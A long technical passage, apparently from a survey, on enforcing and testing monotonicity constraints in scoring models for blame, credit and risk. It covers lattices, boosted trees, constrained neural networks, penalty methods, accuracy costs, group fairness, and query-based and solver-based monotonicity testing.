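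A lattice allows such interactions. It is a look-up table with an adjustable score at every point of a grid, for instance at each combination of three levels of harm and three levels of care. For a case between grid points, the model takes a weighted average of the surrounding scores. The slope along the harm axis is then a weighted average of the score differences between neighbouring grid points along that axis, so if the score never falls from one grid point to the next, it cannot fall anywhere in between.

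In *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*, Gupta, Louidor and colleagues (2020) train lattices by moving the parameters back towards values that satisfy the constraints after every batch of data, with a longer correction at the end. The finished model satisfies the constraints to within rounding error. This guarantee is easier to lose than the one from squaring the weights, because later retraining the lattice without the corrections can break it.

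A lattice also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 20 grid points for each of ten inputs, the table has 20¹⁰ entries, or about ten trillion (Gupta, Marla and colleagues, 2021, *PenDer*). In practice, developers average many small lattices, each using a few inputs. One model in *Multidimensional Shape Constraints* combines 50 lattices, each using 6 to 10 of the 19 inputs.

Boosted trees are probably the easiest option, since the popular programs include monotonicity constraints and the user only has to state a direction for each input. A decision tree repeatedly splits the cases in two and gives each final group a value. The program rejects any split on harm that would give the more harmful side the lower value. It also sets a boundary between the two sides' values that later splits on either side may not cross. Every tree is then monotonic, and so is their sum.

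A tree's score moves in steps and stays flat beyond the last split. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* found that tree scores stopped distinguishing between cases when inputs were pushed beyond the training range, while a strictly increasing model kept ranking them. In a model of blame, an act far worse than any in the data would therefore get the same score as the worst one in it. This satisfies the weak norm, which allows ties, but Bentham would have objected to it. Adding a small rising term such as 0.001z to the score makes any of these models strictly monotonic.

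Kolmogorov-Arnold networks put an adjustable curve on every connection, where an ordinary network has a single weight. In the monotonic version that Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, propose, each curve is a spline, a smooth curve made by adding up small overlapping bumps of different heights. The spline rises if each height is greater than the one before, so the first height is a free number ω₁ and every later one adds an exponential:

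γₖ = γₖ₋₁ + exp(ωₖ).

With ω = (0.1, −3, −1), the heights are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.52. The heights stay in increasing order whatever values training gives ω. Exponentials also keep the weights on the curves positive. An earlier design, MonoKAN, guaranteed monotonicity only for some parameter values and had to correct the parameters during training. Both designs are attractive because a developer can plot every curve, but in a network with several layers a single plot does not show an input's total effect on the score.

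### Adding a steep enough line

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, leave the signs of the weights alone and limit their size. Suppose that no input can change the output of a network g by more than λ per unit, in either direction. Adding a line with slope λ for each constrained input gives

f(x) = g(x) + λ × (sum of the constrained inputs).

The slope of g lies between −λ and λ, so the slope of f in a constrained input lies between 0 and 2λ. If λ is 0.05 per day in hospital, the steepest possible fall in g cancels the line's rise of 0.05 per day and leaves the score flat.

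To limit g's slopes, Nolte and colleagues scale down the weights so that the product of the layers' norms, which measure how much each layer can amplify a change, is at most λ. They use a type of norm that limits the slope in each input separately. The more familiar Euclidean norm would limit the sum of the squared slopes to λ². If g then fell at the full rate λ in one input, it would have to be flat in every other, so f could never be flat in two constrained inputs at once. They also replace ReLU with an activation that sorts small groups of numbers, because ReLU weakens the signal and makes the steepest permitted slopes hard to reach.

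This design also prevents sudden jumps. With λ at 0.05, one more day in hospital can add at most 0.10 to the score, so blame cannot jump from 0.1 to 0.9 between the ninth and tenth days. The disadvantage is that somebody has to choose λ. Kim and Lee note that the model cannot learn a relationship steeper than the limit allows. A moral boundary that should be sharp, such as that between a victim who survives and one who dies, needs a large λ or a suitable scale for that input.

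### Norms about two inputs

The norm that a felony must count at least as much as a misdemeanour compares two slopes. Gupta, Louidor and colleagues call this *monotonic dominance*:

∂f/∂F ≥ ∂f/∂M ≥ 0,

where F and M are the numbers of felonies and misdemeanours. It is Chen and Ye's strong pairwise norm in the language of slopes. In an additive model, the felony curve must then be at least as steep at its flattest point as the misdemeanour curve is at its steepest. If the first misdemeanour adds 0.24, as in Chen and Ye's unconstrained model, every felony has to add at least 0.24, including the tenth.

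Because this constraint was too restrictive for their models, Gupta, Louidor and colleagues also propose *range dominance*. It requires only that moving felonies from their minimum to their maximum changes the score at least as much as doing the same with misdemeanours. This is a poor substitute when the norm is about what people deserve. Suppose one felony adds 0.05 to the score, two add 0.10 in total and three add 0.60, while one or more misdemeanours add 0.30. Range dominance holds, yet a person with one misdemeanour scores higher than a person with one felony.

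Changing the inputs solves the problem for every architecture described so far. The model takes F and the total T = F + M instead of F and M, and its score must be non-decreasing in both. Replacing a misdemeanour with a felony raises F and leaves T the same, so the score cannot fall. Any score that satisfies the norm can be written in this form. If a felony should count at least as much as three misdemeanours, T becomes 3F + M.

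Even an additive model can then handle the case that defeated Chen and Ye's, in which a defendant with one offence of each kind scored higher than one with two felonies. Let the curve for F have the values 0, 0.20 and 0.30, and the curve for T the values 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.27:

| Felonies | Score, no misdemeanours | Score, one misdemeanour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
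| 2 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Two felonies now score 0.55 and one offence of each kind 0.45.

The misdemeanour adds 0.10 to a clean record, 0.05 after one felony and 0.02 after two. Gupta, Louidor and colleagues call an input with this effect on another a *diminisher*, and one way to require it is

∂²f/∂F∂M ≤ 0.

The opposite sign makes two inputs complements, as when harm should matter more the more clearly somebody intended it. A lattice can enforce either condition through inequalities between neighbouring grid points. But an increasing function may not preserve these conditions, so a raw score can satisfy one of them while the probability a sigmoid produces from it does not. Monotonicity and monotonic dominance survive the sigmoid, but range dominance may also fail. A developer who needs a condition to hold for the final score therefore has to check whether the constraint applies to the raw score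 or the probability.

### Penalties and why they guarantee nothing

In "monotonicity hints", the earliest penalty method, from 1996, Sill and Yaser Abu-Mostafa generated artificial pairs of cases and penalized the model for scoring them in the wrong order. *PenDer* penalizes slopes instead. For each training case, it adds a cost proportional to

max(0, −∂f/∂z)²,

which is zero when the slope is in the right direction and grows with the size of the error. A second term carries a separate multiplier for each case, and the multiplier rises as long as the violation persists.

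Gupta, Marla and colleagues tested *PenDer* on law school applications by raising each test applicant's LSAT score through its whole range. The predicted chance of admission never fell for 44% of applicants with an ordinary network and for 100% with *PenDer*. On data about airline extras, they wanted the probability of a purchase to fall as the price rose, but more and more slowly. The predictions always fell, but only 98% of them had the right curvature.

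Their comparison with a lattice shows that a model can be guaranteed to satisfy a norm without using the constrained input. The lattice satisfied the LSAT norm, but its predictions did not change with the LSAT score at all. It was exactly as accurate as *PenDer*, at 74.87%. A lattice can represent a rising curve, so the cause was probably the training and not the constraint. Either way, a developer should check that a constrained input affects the predictions.

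Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025) object in *DIM* that other penalties have no reference for correct behaviour. Their method fits a straight line to the model's own predictions for a batch of cases, puts the cases in order of prediction and penalizes each step where the prediction rises by less than the line implies. But the cases differ in every input, so a driver who did far more harm than the previous one, but scores only slightly higher because they were driving more slowly, adds to the penalty without violating the norm. If the predictions fall in a perfectly straight line as harm rises, the fitted line falls with them and the penalty is zero. The method may still improve predictions, but a low penalty is weak evidence that the norm holds.

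Penalties aimed at the right quantity have a different problem, since training can only compute them at a finite number of points. Suppose all the training cases have whole days in hospital, and the model has learned

score = 0.8 − 0.02z + (0.05/2π) sin(2πz).

The score's slope after z days is −0.02 + 0.05 cos(2πz). The training cases all fall on whole days, where the slope is +0.03, so a penalty on negative slopes at those cases is exactly zero. Yet the score falls from 0.76 after two days to 0.62 after nine.

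No real model is likely to look like this, and comparing pairs of whole days would expose it immediately. The realistic danger is a violation where there are few or no cases. At the bottom of the LSAT range, for example, a penalty computed at training cases would have little effect on the reversal that Wang and Gupta found. Artificial pairs can cover such gaps, but when a model has many inputs they cannot cover every combination. On the simulated risk data in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, models trained with a penalty still produced violations.

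Some developers estimate a trained model's uncertainty by switching off random units and comparing the results. The same paper points out that a network with non-negative weights stays monotonic whichever units are switched off, whereas a penalty applied to the full network does not guarantee that the reduced networks are monotonic. The non-negative network stays monotonic because removing a unit is the same as setting its weights to zero.

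A developer who trains a model with a penalty can be certain that it follows the norm only if the trained model can be checked completely. In an additive model, the effect of one input does not depend on the others, so if the input is a count from 0 to 3, comparing its effect at those four values shows whether the model breaks the norm. For larger models, the developer can raise the penalty until formal verification finds no violation. Penalties also have an advantage when the norm is in doubt, because strong evidence in the data can still outweigh them.

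| Method | What it guarantees | What it can represent | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights with ReLU | No violations, whatever the weights | Only convex effects, which never level off | A direction for each constrained input |
| Min-max network | No violations | Any continuous monotonic function, but hard to train | Directions; number and size of groups |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana's three activations | No violations | Any continuous monotonic function | Directions; share of neurons for each activation |
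| Sartor and colleagues' sign-dependent activation | No violations | Any continuous monotonic function, with at least four layers | Directions |
| Additive model with ordered points | No violations once the points are in order | Any monotonic curve for each input, but no interactions | Directions; positions of the points |
| Lattice | No violations after the final correction, up to rounding | Interactions and norms about two inputs; size grows exponentially | Directions; grid; groups of inputs |
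| Limited network plus a line | No violations, and no jumps above a set size | Monotonic functions with slopes up to 2λ | Directions; λ; scale of each input |
| Boosted trees | No violations | Step functions, flat beyond the data | Directions |
| Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold network | No violations, whatever the parameters | Combinations of rising curves that can be plotted | Directions; number of bumps in each spline |
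| Penalty | Nothing beyond the points checked | Anything the unconstrained model can | Directions; strength of the penalty; where to apply it; a later audit |

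## What does the constraint cost in accuracy, and what does it do to group fairness?

A monotonicity constraint reduces the set of functions a model can learn. If all the excluded functions are wrong, the constraint doesn't lower accuracy and may raise it, because the model can no longer fit noise that runs against the norm. If the right function is among those excluded, the model can't learn it, however much data it gets.

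### True norms and false ones

Suppose people rate how much blame a driver deserves, from 0 to 10, for injuring one, two, three or four people, and the average ratings are 6.0, 6.4, 5.8 and 6.6. The drop at three victims breaks the norm that more harm never lowers blame. The standard repair, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, finds neighbouring values in the wrong order and replaces each with their average. Here it merges 6.4 and 5.8, giving 6.0, 6.1, 6.1 and 6.6. If a merged value fell below the one before it, the algorithm would merge again. It can also weight each value by its number of ratings. If three times as many people had rated the two-victim case as the three-victim case, the merged value would be 6.25.

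The result, called a projection, is the sequence that never falls and has the smallest squared distance to the original. Wang and Gupta point out that the same algorithm can project a whole model, one combination of the other inputs at a time.

Write f for the fitted values, p for their projection, g for the truth and ‖·‖² for a sum of squared differences. If g never falls, then

‖f − g‖² ≥ ‖f − p‖² + ‖p − g‖².

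A weighted average of two sequences that never fall also never falls, so every point on the straight line from p to g satisfies the norm. If the angle at p between f and g were acute, a short step from p towards g would end closer to f, which is impossible because p is already the closest sequence to f that satisfies the norm. The angle is therefore at least a right angle. The inequality then follows as in Pythagoras' theorem, so the projection's squared error is lower than the fit's by at least the squared size of the correction.

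| | 1 victim | 2 victims | 3 victims | 4 victims | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed truth | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.6 | – |
| Average ratings | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 0.36 |
| After pooling | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 0.18 |

Pooling halves the total error here, but it makes the estimate for two victims worse, since the raw average of 6.4 was correct. The theorem applies only to the total error, not to the error in a single case or to classification accuracy. For example, if a court treats every rating above 6.2 as serious, the raw averages classify three of the four cases correctly and the pooled ones only two.

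Now suppose that 6.0, 6.4, 5.8 and 6.6 are the true averages, because people blame the driver less for three victims than for two. The best constrained model still gives 6.1 for both of those cases, and its total squared error stays at 0.18 even with a million raters. With few raters, enforcing the false norm can still reduce the expected error. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, a common score for the two middle cases has a lower expected error than separate averages until each case has about 22 raters.

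Krasnov and colleagues tested the constraint where it should help, on random polynomials that rise in every input. Their monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold network had median squared errors of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05 with two, four and six inputs, while the ordinary version had 0.02, 105 and 16,063. Errors that large probably reflect an unstable network more than the missing constraint, so the size of the gain is not typical.

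### A ceiling on the cost

Like the lattice that ignored the LSAT score, any model that ignores an input satisfies every weak norm about it. The best constrained model is therefore at least as good as the best model without the constrained inputs. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, draws the consequence:

0 ≤ cost of the constraint ≤ cost of dropping the constrained inputs.

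In the blame example, a model that ignores the number of victims predicts 6.2 for everybody, and its total squared error is 0.40. If the norm is false, enforcing it adds 0.18 to the squared error, a little under half of the error that using the number of victims removes.

The ceiling makes a small loss of accuracy hard to interpret. Kriuk used boosted trees to predict the severity of 26,681 fires in Europe and Asia from temperature, humidity, wind and rain, and constrained each of the four to its textbook direction. Accuracy was measured by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of three severity classes equal weight. When the model also received the fire's latitude and longitude, the constraints lowered macro-F1 by only 0.047, even though the unconstrained model had gone against the textbook directions in about 48% of checks. Without the coordinates, the same kind of constraints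 lowered it by 0.347. Location already accounts for much of the weather, so a model given the location can do without the weather, and a wrong constraint on the weather barely lowers its score.

A blame model that receives the victim's hospital bill likewise barely needs the number of days in hospital, so enforcing either a norm about those days or its opposite will appear to reduce accuracy very little. If dropping an input reduces accuracy by less than the measurement noise, we can't use accuracy to settle a dispute about the input's direction. Kriuk therefore recommends training two models before any constrained one, with and without the inputs in question, and not trying to measure the constraint's loss of accuracy if the two perform about equally well. In the fire experiments, the noise was at least 0.022.

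These results describe the best model of each kind. A real constrained model can fall short of the ceiling if the constraint makes training harder, and Kriuk treats a clear shortfall as a sign of a fault in the training.

### Comparisons with and without the constraint

The cleanest evidence comes from Koklev, who tested five data sets, including the Taiwanese one. On each, he used three popular programs to train boosted trees with and without constraints, keeping the training cases and the range of settings the same. The Brier score in the last column is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so it is close to the quantity in the projection theorem.

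| Data | Training cases | Constrained inputs | Relative loss of AUC | Relative rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | −0.7% to 1.9% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | 12.7% to 13.0% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 0.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
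| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | −0.2% to 0.1% |

Koklev concludes that constraints barely reduce accuracy on large data sets and reduce it most on smaller ones with many constrained inputs. The number of constraints seems a more likely cause than the size of the data set. A true norm should help most when data are scarce, and the smallest data set, which had only four constraints, showed no detectable loss. However, it had only 300 test cases, so a loss of 1% or 2% could easily have gone undetected.

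In the Polish data, the constraints cover 41 accounting ratios, and all the 95% intervals for both measures exclude zero. Squared error rose, but it should have fallen or stayed about the same if all 41 norms were true. Some of the norms are probably false for these companies, or the programs enforce so many constraints at once too crudely. The constraints made the ranking of companies slightly worse and the probabilities much worse, so the AUC figure alone would have made the damage look minor. The worse probabilities matter wherever somebody reads the score as an amount of risk or blame.

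### The shared benchmarks

Papers on monotonic networks mostly compare methods on data sets that Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) assembled in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*. Besides COMPAS, these include Loan Defaulter, which uses Lending Club records, and Blog Feedback, which is used to predict how many comments a post will get in the next 24 hours. The table combines results from Sartor and colleagues (2025) and Krasnov and colleagues (2026). For Blog Feedback, lower is better.

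| Method | COMPAS, accuracy | Loan Defaulter, accuracy | Blog Feedback, root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max network | 67.8 ± 0.1% | 64.9 ± 0.1% | 0.163 ± 0.001 |
| Deep lattice network (layers of lattices) | 67.9 ± 0.3% | 65.1 ± 0.2% | 0.161 ± 0.001 |
| XGBoost with constraints | 68.5 ± 0.1% | 63.7 ± 0.1% | 0.176 ± 0.005 |
| Penalty, raised until verification succeeds | 68.8 ± 0.2% | 65.2 ± 0.1% | 0.158 ± 0.001 |
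| MonoKAN | 69.0 ± 0.0% | 65.3 ± 0.1% | 0.155 ± 0.000 |
| Three activations in one layer | 69.2 ± 0.2% | 65.3 ± 0.1% | 0.154 ± 0.001 |
| Non-negative weights with sigmoids | 69.3 ± 0.1% | 65.2 ± 0.1% | 0.154 ± 0.001 |
| Limited network plus a line | 69.3 ± 0.1% | 65.4 ± 0.1% | 0.160 ± 0.001 |
| Capped ReLU with exponential weights | 69.3 ± 0.9% | 65.0 ± 0.1% | 0.150 ± 0.001 |
| Sign-dependent activation | 69.5 ± 0.1% | 65.4 ± 0.1% | 0.149 ± 0.001 |
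| Smoothed min-max network | 69.5 ± 0.1% | 65.4 ± 0.03% | 0.192 ± 0.002 |
| Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold network | 69.6 ± 0.00% | 65.5 ± 0.00% | 0.154 ± 0.001 |

Every model in the table is monotonic, including XGBoost, so the table cannot show how much the constraint reduces accuracy. The closest substitute for Loan Defaulter is Koklev's result on other Lending Club records, where the constraint reduced accuracy by almost nothing. For COMPAS, Chen and Zhang corrected the monotonicity violations in their additive models, and the error hardly changed.

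The table also can't be used to rank the better methods on COMPAS. The test set has 1,235 defendants, so an accuracy near 69% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The table's error bars are much smaller because they mostly describe how results vary when the same method is retrained; Liu and colleagues, for example, averaged over three runs. Eight methods score between 69.0% and 69.6%, a range of about seven defendants. Even if two of these methods were tested on the same people and gave different predictions for only 5% of them, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about eight defendants. Krasnov and colleagues warn against reading their own tiny error bars as precise.

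Loan Defaulter has 70,212 test cases, so the differences between methods are more reliable. XGBoost's deficit of almost two points is real, and the min-max network's deficit of half a point probably is too. The three or four best methods are still too close to separate. On Blog Feedback, a method's settings can affect the error more than the choice of method. The smoothed min-max network has an error of 0.192 in its standard version and 0.154 in a smaller one, and this gap covers most of the range of errors in the table.

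The older baselines also need careful interpretation. Networks with non-negative weights reached only 67.3% accuracy on COMPAS in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 69.3% in Sartor and colleagues'. Sartor and colleagues used sigmoids, while Liu and colleagues probably used ReLU, which would have limited their networks to convex functions. The two-point difference between these results for the same simple method is larger than the spread of results in the table.

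These data sets are an easy test for a constrained model. The norms cover 4 of 13 inputs in COMPAS, 5 of 28 in Loan Defaulter and 8 of 276 in Blog Feedback. On COMPAS, Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% accuracy with a network of 37 parameters, while the penalized and verified network used 23,112 to reach 68.8%. A task that 37 parameters can handle is a poor test of whether an architecture is flexible enough. The Polish data are a harder test because nearly two thirds of the inputs are constrained, and there the constraints did reduce accuracy.

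### When the test set rewards the wrong model

All of these comparisons assume that the test labels are right for the purpose. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a well-known case in which they were not. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that kept their death rate low.

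In an invented example, asthmatics make up 15% of patients, and 5% of them die, compared with 11% of other patients. Without intensive care, 20% of the asthmatics would have died. An unconstrained model predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatics and does well on the test set, because the asthmatics in it received the same intensive care. A model that predicted 20% would be the right guide to who needs an intensive care bed, but it would do much worse on the test set.

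A constraint that asthma must never lower the predicted risk fixes only part of this. If asthma is the only input, the best constrained model gives everybody the pooled rate, 10.1%. It no longer ranks asthmatics as safer, but its prediction is still far below 20%, and its test error is higher than the dangerous model's. The developer cannot simply add the missing information, the treatment, as an input, because nobody knows it when the patient arrives. Caruana and colleagues instead used an additive model whose curves doctors can inspect and correct. A doctor who knows the true risk can raise the asthma term well above zero, which a monotonicity constraint would permit but not require.

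Biased labels mislead in the same way. Cole and Williamson note that police record more crime where they patrol more. Arrest records therefore partly measure policing, and a model that predicts crime better could still score worse on a test set that counts arrests. To tell whether a constraint has made the model better or worse, the developer needs some cases without the bias, such as patients from a hospital with a different admission policy or conduct labelled by a second panel.

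### Gaps between groups

A rule that favours poorer applicants, all else equal, does not guarantee that they score at least as high on average as richer applicants. Wang and Gupta call this group-level property "one-sided statistical parity". It can fail because of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total.

Here is an invented example. A college scores applicants from richer and poorer schools, some with a strong academic record and some with a weak one:

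| | Score, strong record | Score, weak record | Share with a strong record | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer schools | 0.80 | 0.30 | 70% | 0.65 |
| Poorer schools | 0.85 | 0.35 | 30% | 0.50 |

Every applicant from a poorer school scores 0.05 higher than an applicant from a richer school with the same record. The poorer schools' average score is still 0.15 lower because fewer of their applicants have strong records.

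Wang and Gupta proved that the norm limits the gap. Let C be the largest ratio between the share of richer applicants with some record x and the share of poorer applicants with the same record. For scores that are never negative,

average for richer = Σ f(x, richer) P(x | richer)
≤ Σ f(x, poorer) P(x | richer)
≤ C × Σ f(x, poorer) P(x | poorer) = C × average for poorer.

The first inequality is the norm, and the second follows from the definition of C. If both groups have the same mix of records, C is 1 and the poorer group's average cannot be lower. In the example, C is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, so the richer group's average can be at most 1.17. This limit is useless because no score here can exceed 1. The limit also tends to loosen as inputs are added. With ten independent inputs that each have a maximum ratio of 1.3, C is 1.3¹⁰, or almost 14.

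The theorem applies when group membership is itself the constrained input, as poverty is here. If group membership is not an input, f(x, richer) and f(x, poorer) are equal, and the limit holds for any non-negative score, monotonic or not. The theorem therefore provides no assurance about racial gaps in a model whose norms concern convictions. Such a norm could widen a gap if it raises scores for people with long criminal records and such records are more common in one group.

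Projection has mixed effects too. Wang and Gupta showed that projecting a model onto the norm cannot worsen the gap between the richest and poorest groups, or therefore the average gap between neighbouring groups. With more than two groups, it can worsen the gap between two groups in the middle. In their example, 90% of one group and 10% of the next poorer group have a certain record, and everybody else in the two groups scores zero. The scores for that record are 1.0 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, so the group averages are 0.90 and 0.05. Pooling with a higher score from a still richer group raises both scores to 1.5. The averages become 1.35 and 0.15, and the gap grows from 0.85 to 1.2.

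Parity between groups does not guarantee fair treatment of individuals either. If men and women had the same distribution of heights, a sports team could accept every man above the median height and every woman below it. The acceptance rates would be equal, but at any given height the team would accept only one sex.

Wang and Gupta also measured how much more often their models of school funding requests made positive predictions for less poor groups than for poorer ones. Each figure is the largest such gap, in percentage points. The last column shows the gap in equal opportunity, which counts only projects that the website actually classed as exciting.

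| Inputs | Constraints | Largest gap, all projects | Largest gap, exciting projects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 0.704 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.017 | 0.037 |
| 28 | None | 0.751 | 0.397 |
| 28 | 2 | 0.261 | 0.331 |

With two inputs, the constraints removed nearly the whole gap. With 28, they removed about two thirds of it for all projects and a sixth for the exciting ones. Wang and Gupta attribute the weaker effect to the looser limits that come with more inputs. The improvement for exciting projects was only 0.066 points, which would be about one project if a quarter of the roughly 7,300 exciting projects in the test set came from one poverty level.

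### When parity breaks the norm

To reduce gaps between groups, a developer can add a penalty for those gaps during training. Cole and Williamson found that such a penalty can create monotonicity violations. In their simulated example, a classifier accepts applicants based on one test score, and higher scores indicate better performance. Both groups have the same average score, but the majority's scores are more spread out, so most of the very high scores belong to the majority.

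| Classifier | Odds of acceptance, majority relative to minority | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.58 | Accepts everyone above a score of 1 |
| Parity penalty | 1.13 | Scores between 0.9 and 4.0 do worse than 0.9 |
| Parity penalty and monotonicity | 1.11 | Never falls |

The penalized classifier helped the minority with the least loss of performance by favouring a score that many minority members have over higher scores that mostly belong to the majority. An applicant from either group who scored 3 would have done better with a 0.9. The monotonic classifier reached about the same parity by giving lower scorers some chance and making top scorers less certain of a place. Its ratio was slightly better, but this doesn't show that monotonicity improves parity, because the two classifiers may balance parity against performance differently.

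Cole and Williamson repeated the comparison on real data about law students, COMPAS defendants and German borrowers. They trained each type of model 100 times with different weights on parity, always withholding the protected attribute (sex, race or age). At a given level of parity, the monotonic networks were usually about as accurate as the unconstrained ones or slightly less accurate. Cole and Williamson call the loss small and "likely tolerable".

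The law school data show how the violations arise. Women had higher undergraduate grades than men but lower LSAT scores. Under a heavy parity penalty, the unconstrained network learned to rate applicants with high grades more favorably if their LSAT scores were lower, because that combination was more common among women. The same rule applied to both sexes, but many applicants would have gained by doing worse on the test.

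Cole and Williamson measured the share of people in the test set who had grounds for score resentment towards someone else in it. For the monotonic networks, this share is zero by design. For the unconstrained models, the measure misses violations when there are many inputs, because few pairs of people differ only in the constrained inputs. In the German data, two borrowers were comparable only if they matched on 51 other attributes. With only 200 borrowers in the test set, a model could break the norm often and the measured share would still be almost zero.

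## How can a finished model be checked?

An auditor can copy one borrower's record, raise a single constrained input and have the model score both versions. The test set therefore does not need to contain two borrowers who match on 51 attributes. This method works for any model that accepts queries, even if the developer keeps its parameters secret.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 pairs at random and finds no violations. If a fraction p of all such pairs were violations, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 violations per million pairs. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of pairs, provided none is a violation. Lowering it to one in a million therefore takes three million pairs,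 which requires little compute for a small additive model but a lot for a large language model.

The limit applies only to pairs drawn in the same way. Pairs based on real customers include few extreme cases. For example, 3,000 pairs based on randomly chosen Taiwanese borrowers would include only about 17 borrowers who were three or more months behind. Drawing every input evenly from its full range reaches the extremes but leaves few pairs in any one region. Suppose a model errs only where four inputs are all in the top tenth of their ranges, which in a blame score is where the worst acts fall. Only one in 10,000 evenly drawn cases lands there, so 3,000 pairs would miss the region 74% of the time. It is better to sample such regions deliberately and report a separate limit for each.

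The distance between the two cases being compared also affects how often a test finds a violation. For example, a blame score might rise by 0.01 for each day in hospital from 0 to 100, except for a fall of 0.015 between days 40 and 41. Only 3 of the 5,050 pairs of days show the fall, because over longer gaps the surrounding rise outweighs it. Among neighbouring days, 1 pair in 100 shows it. But if a score rises slowly from day 0 to day 49, then drops below its starting level at day 50 and stays there through day 99, only 1 of the 99 neighbouring pairs is in the wrong order, compared with about half of all pairs. A sensible test therefore compares both nearby and distant cases.

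Changing one input at a time around a single case can also mislead, because it doesn't test combinations of changes. Liu and colleagues trained a small network on the COMPAS data with a penalty for monotonicity violations. For one defendant, the predicted risk rose as required with each of the four constrained inputs, such as prior convictions, when they varied it alone. But lowering several of these inputs together raised the predicted risk.

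### How many queries a test needs

Computer scientists have studied this question for more than two decades, usually for functions that should be monotonic in all their inputs. They call a function *ε-far* from monotonic if at least a fraction ε of its outputs would have to change to make it monotonic. A tester must accept monotonic functions and reject ε-far ones, both with high probability. It may accept or reject functions in between.

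The simplest method, the edge tester, picks random pairs of cases that differ in one yes/no input. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) shows that if a yes/no function of n such inputs is ε-far from monotonic, each pair has at least an ε/n chance of exposing a violation. When a norm covers only some inputs, the auditor can set the others at random and change only the constrained ones, and n is then the number of constrained inputs. With four of them and ε = 1%, each pair has at least a 0.25% chance of exposing a violation, so 1,200 pairs give a 95% chance of detection.

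This offers only limited reassurance. A model with 20 yes/no inputs has about a million possible cases, and it could need changes to nearly 10,500 of them to become monotone and still not count as 1%-far. The theory also weights every combination of inputs equally, whether it describes thousands of people or nobody.

Testing numerical scores takes about as many queries as the edge tester uses. *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012) gives a sufficient number of queries proportional to n/ε for yes/no inputs and to (n log k)/ε for inputs with k levels each, so going from 10 levels to 100 only about doubles the number of queries. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2013), in *An optimal lower bound for monotonicity testing over hypergrids*, proved that no tester can do substantially better on such grids, even if it uses earlier answers to choose its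 next query.

Final decisions, such as approve or reject, are easier to test than scores. For a fixed ε, the best method needs only about √n queries, and Chen, Chen and colleagues proved in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (2025) that almost that many are necessary. *A d^(1/2+o(1)) Monotonicity Tester for Boolean Functions on d-Dimensional Hypergrids* (2023) shows that a similar number of queries is enough for inputs with many levels or continuous values, regardless of the number of levels.

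In all of these results, the tester chooses the cases. Black (2023), in *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Sample-Based Testing and Learning of k-Monotone Functions*, studied testers that see only randomly drawn cases and found that the number they need grows exponentially, roughly like e raised to the power √n/ε. Random cases are rarely comparable. With 20 yes/no inputs, there is only about a 0.6% chance that one of two random cases is at least as high as the other on every input. An auditor who receives only a log of past decisions is therefore much worse off than one who can query the model.

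### Letting a solver choose the pairs

Testing random pairs wastes most queries on cases the model orders correctly. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, choose queries by studying a simpler copy of the model. They run the model on many cases, mostly random ones, and fit a decision tree to the outputs. They then translate the tree into logical formulas and give these to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. The solver looks for two cases that the tree puts in the wrong order.

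Their example is a decision tree for loans that fits five training examples perfectly. The tree gives an applicant with an income of 30,000 dollars a high loan if their current contract has length 9, but only a medium loan if it has length 10, although a longer contract should help. A solver finds such a pair immediately. The original model may not make the same mistake, so the method scores both cases with the model itself. It also generates variations of the pair by forbidding values already used or reversing conditions along the tree's branches. If the model scores all these pairs correctly, its outputs become new training data for the tree, and the search starts again.

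Sharma and Wehrheim tried this on 90 models, made by training nine algorithms on ten data sets. One of the algorithms was LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, with its monotonicity constraints switched on. They compared the method with ordinary property-based testing, which generates random cases, and with adaptive random testing, which spreads its pairs as far apart as possible.

| Models | Number | Caught with a solver | Caught by adaptive random testing | Caught by property-based testing |
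|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without constraints | 80 | 66 | 58 | 42 |
| LightGBM with constraints | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The three methods together found norm violations in 75 of the 80 unconstrained models. The random methods stopped after about 1,000 pairs, and finding no violations in that many pairs only rules out violation rates above 0.3%. They would probably have found violations in more models if they had tested more pairs, but the solver also took less time on every model.

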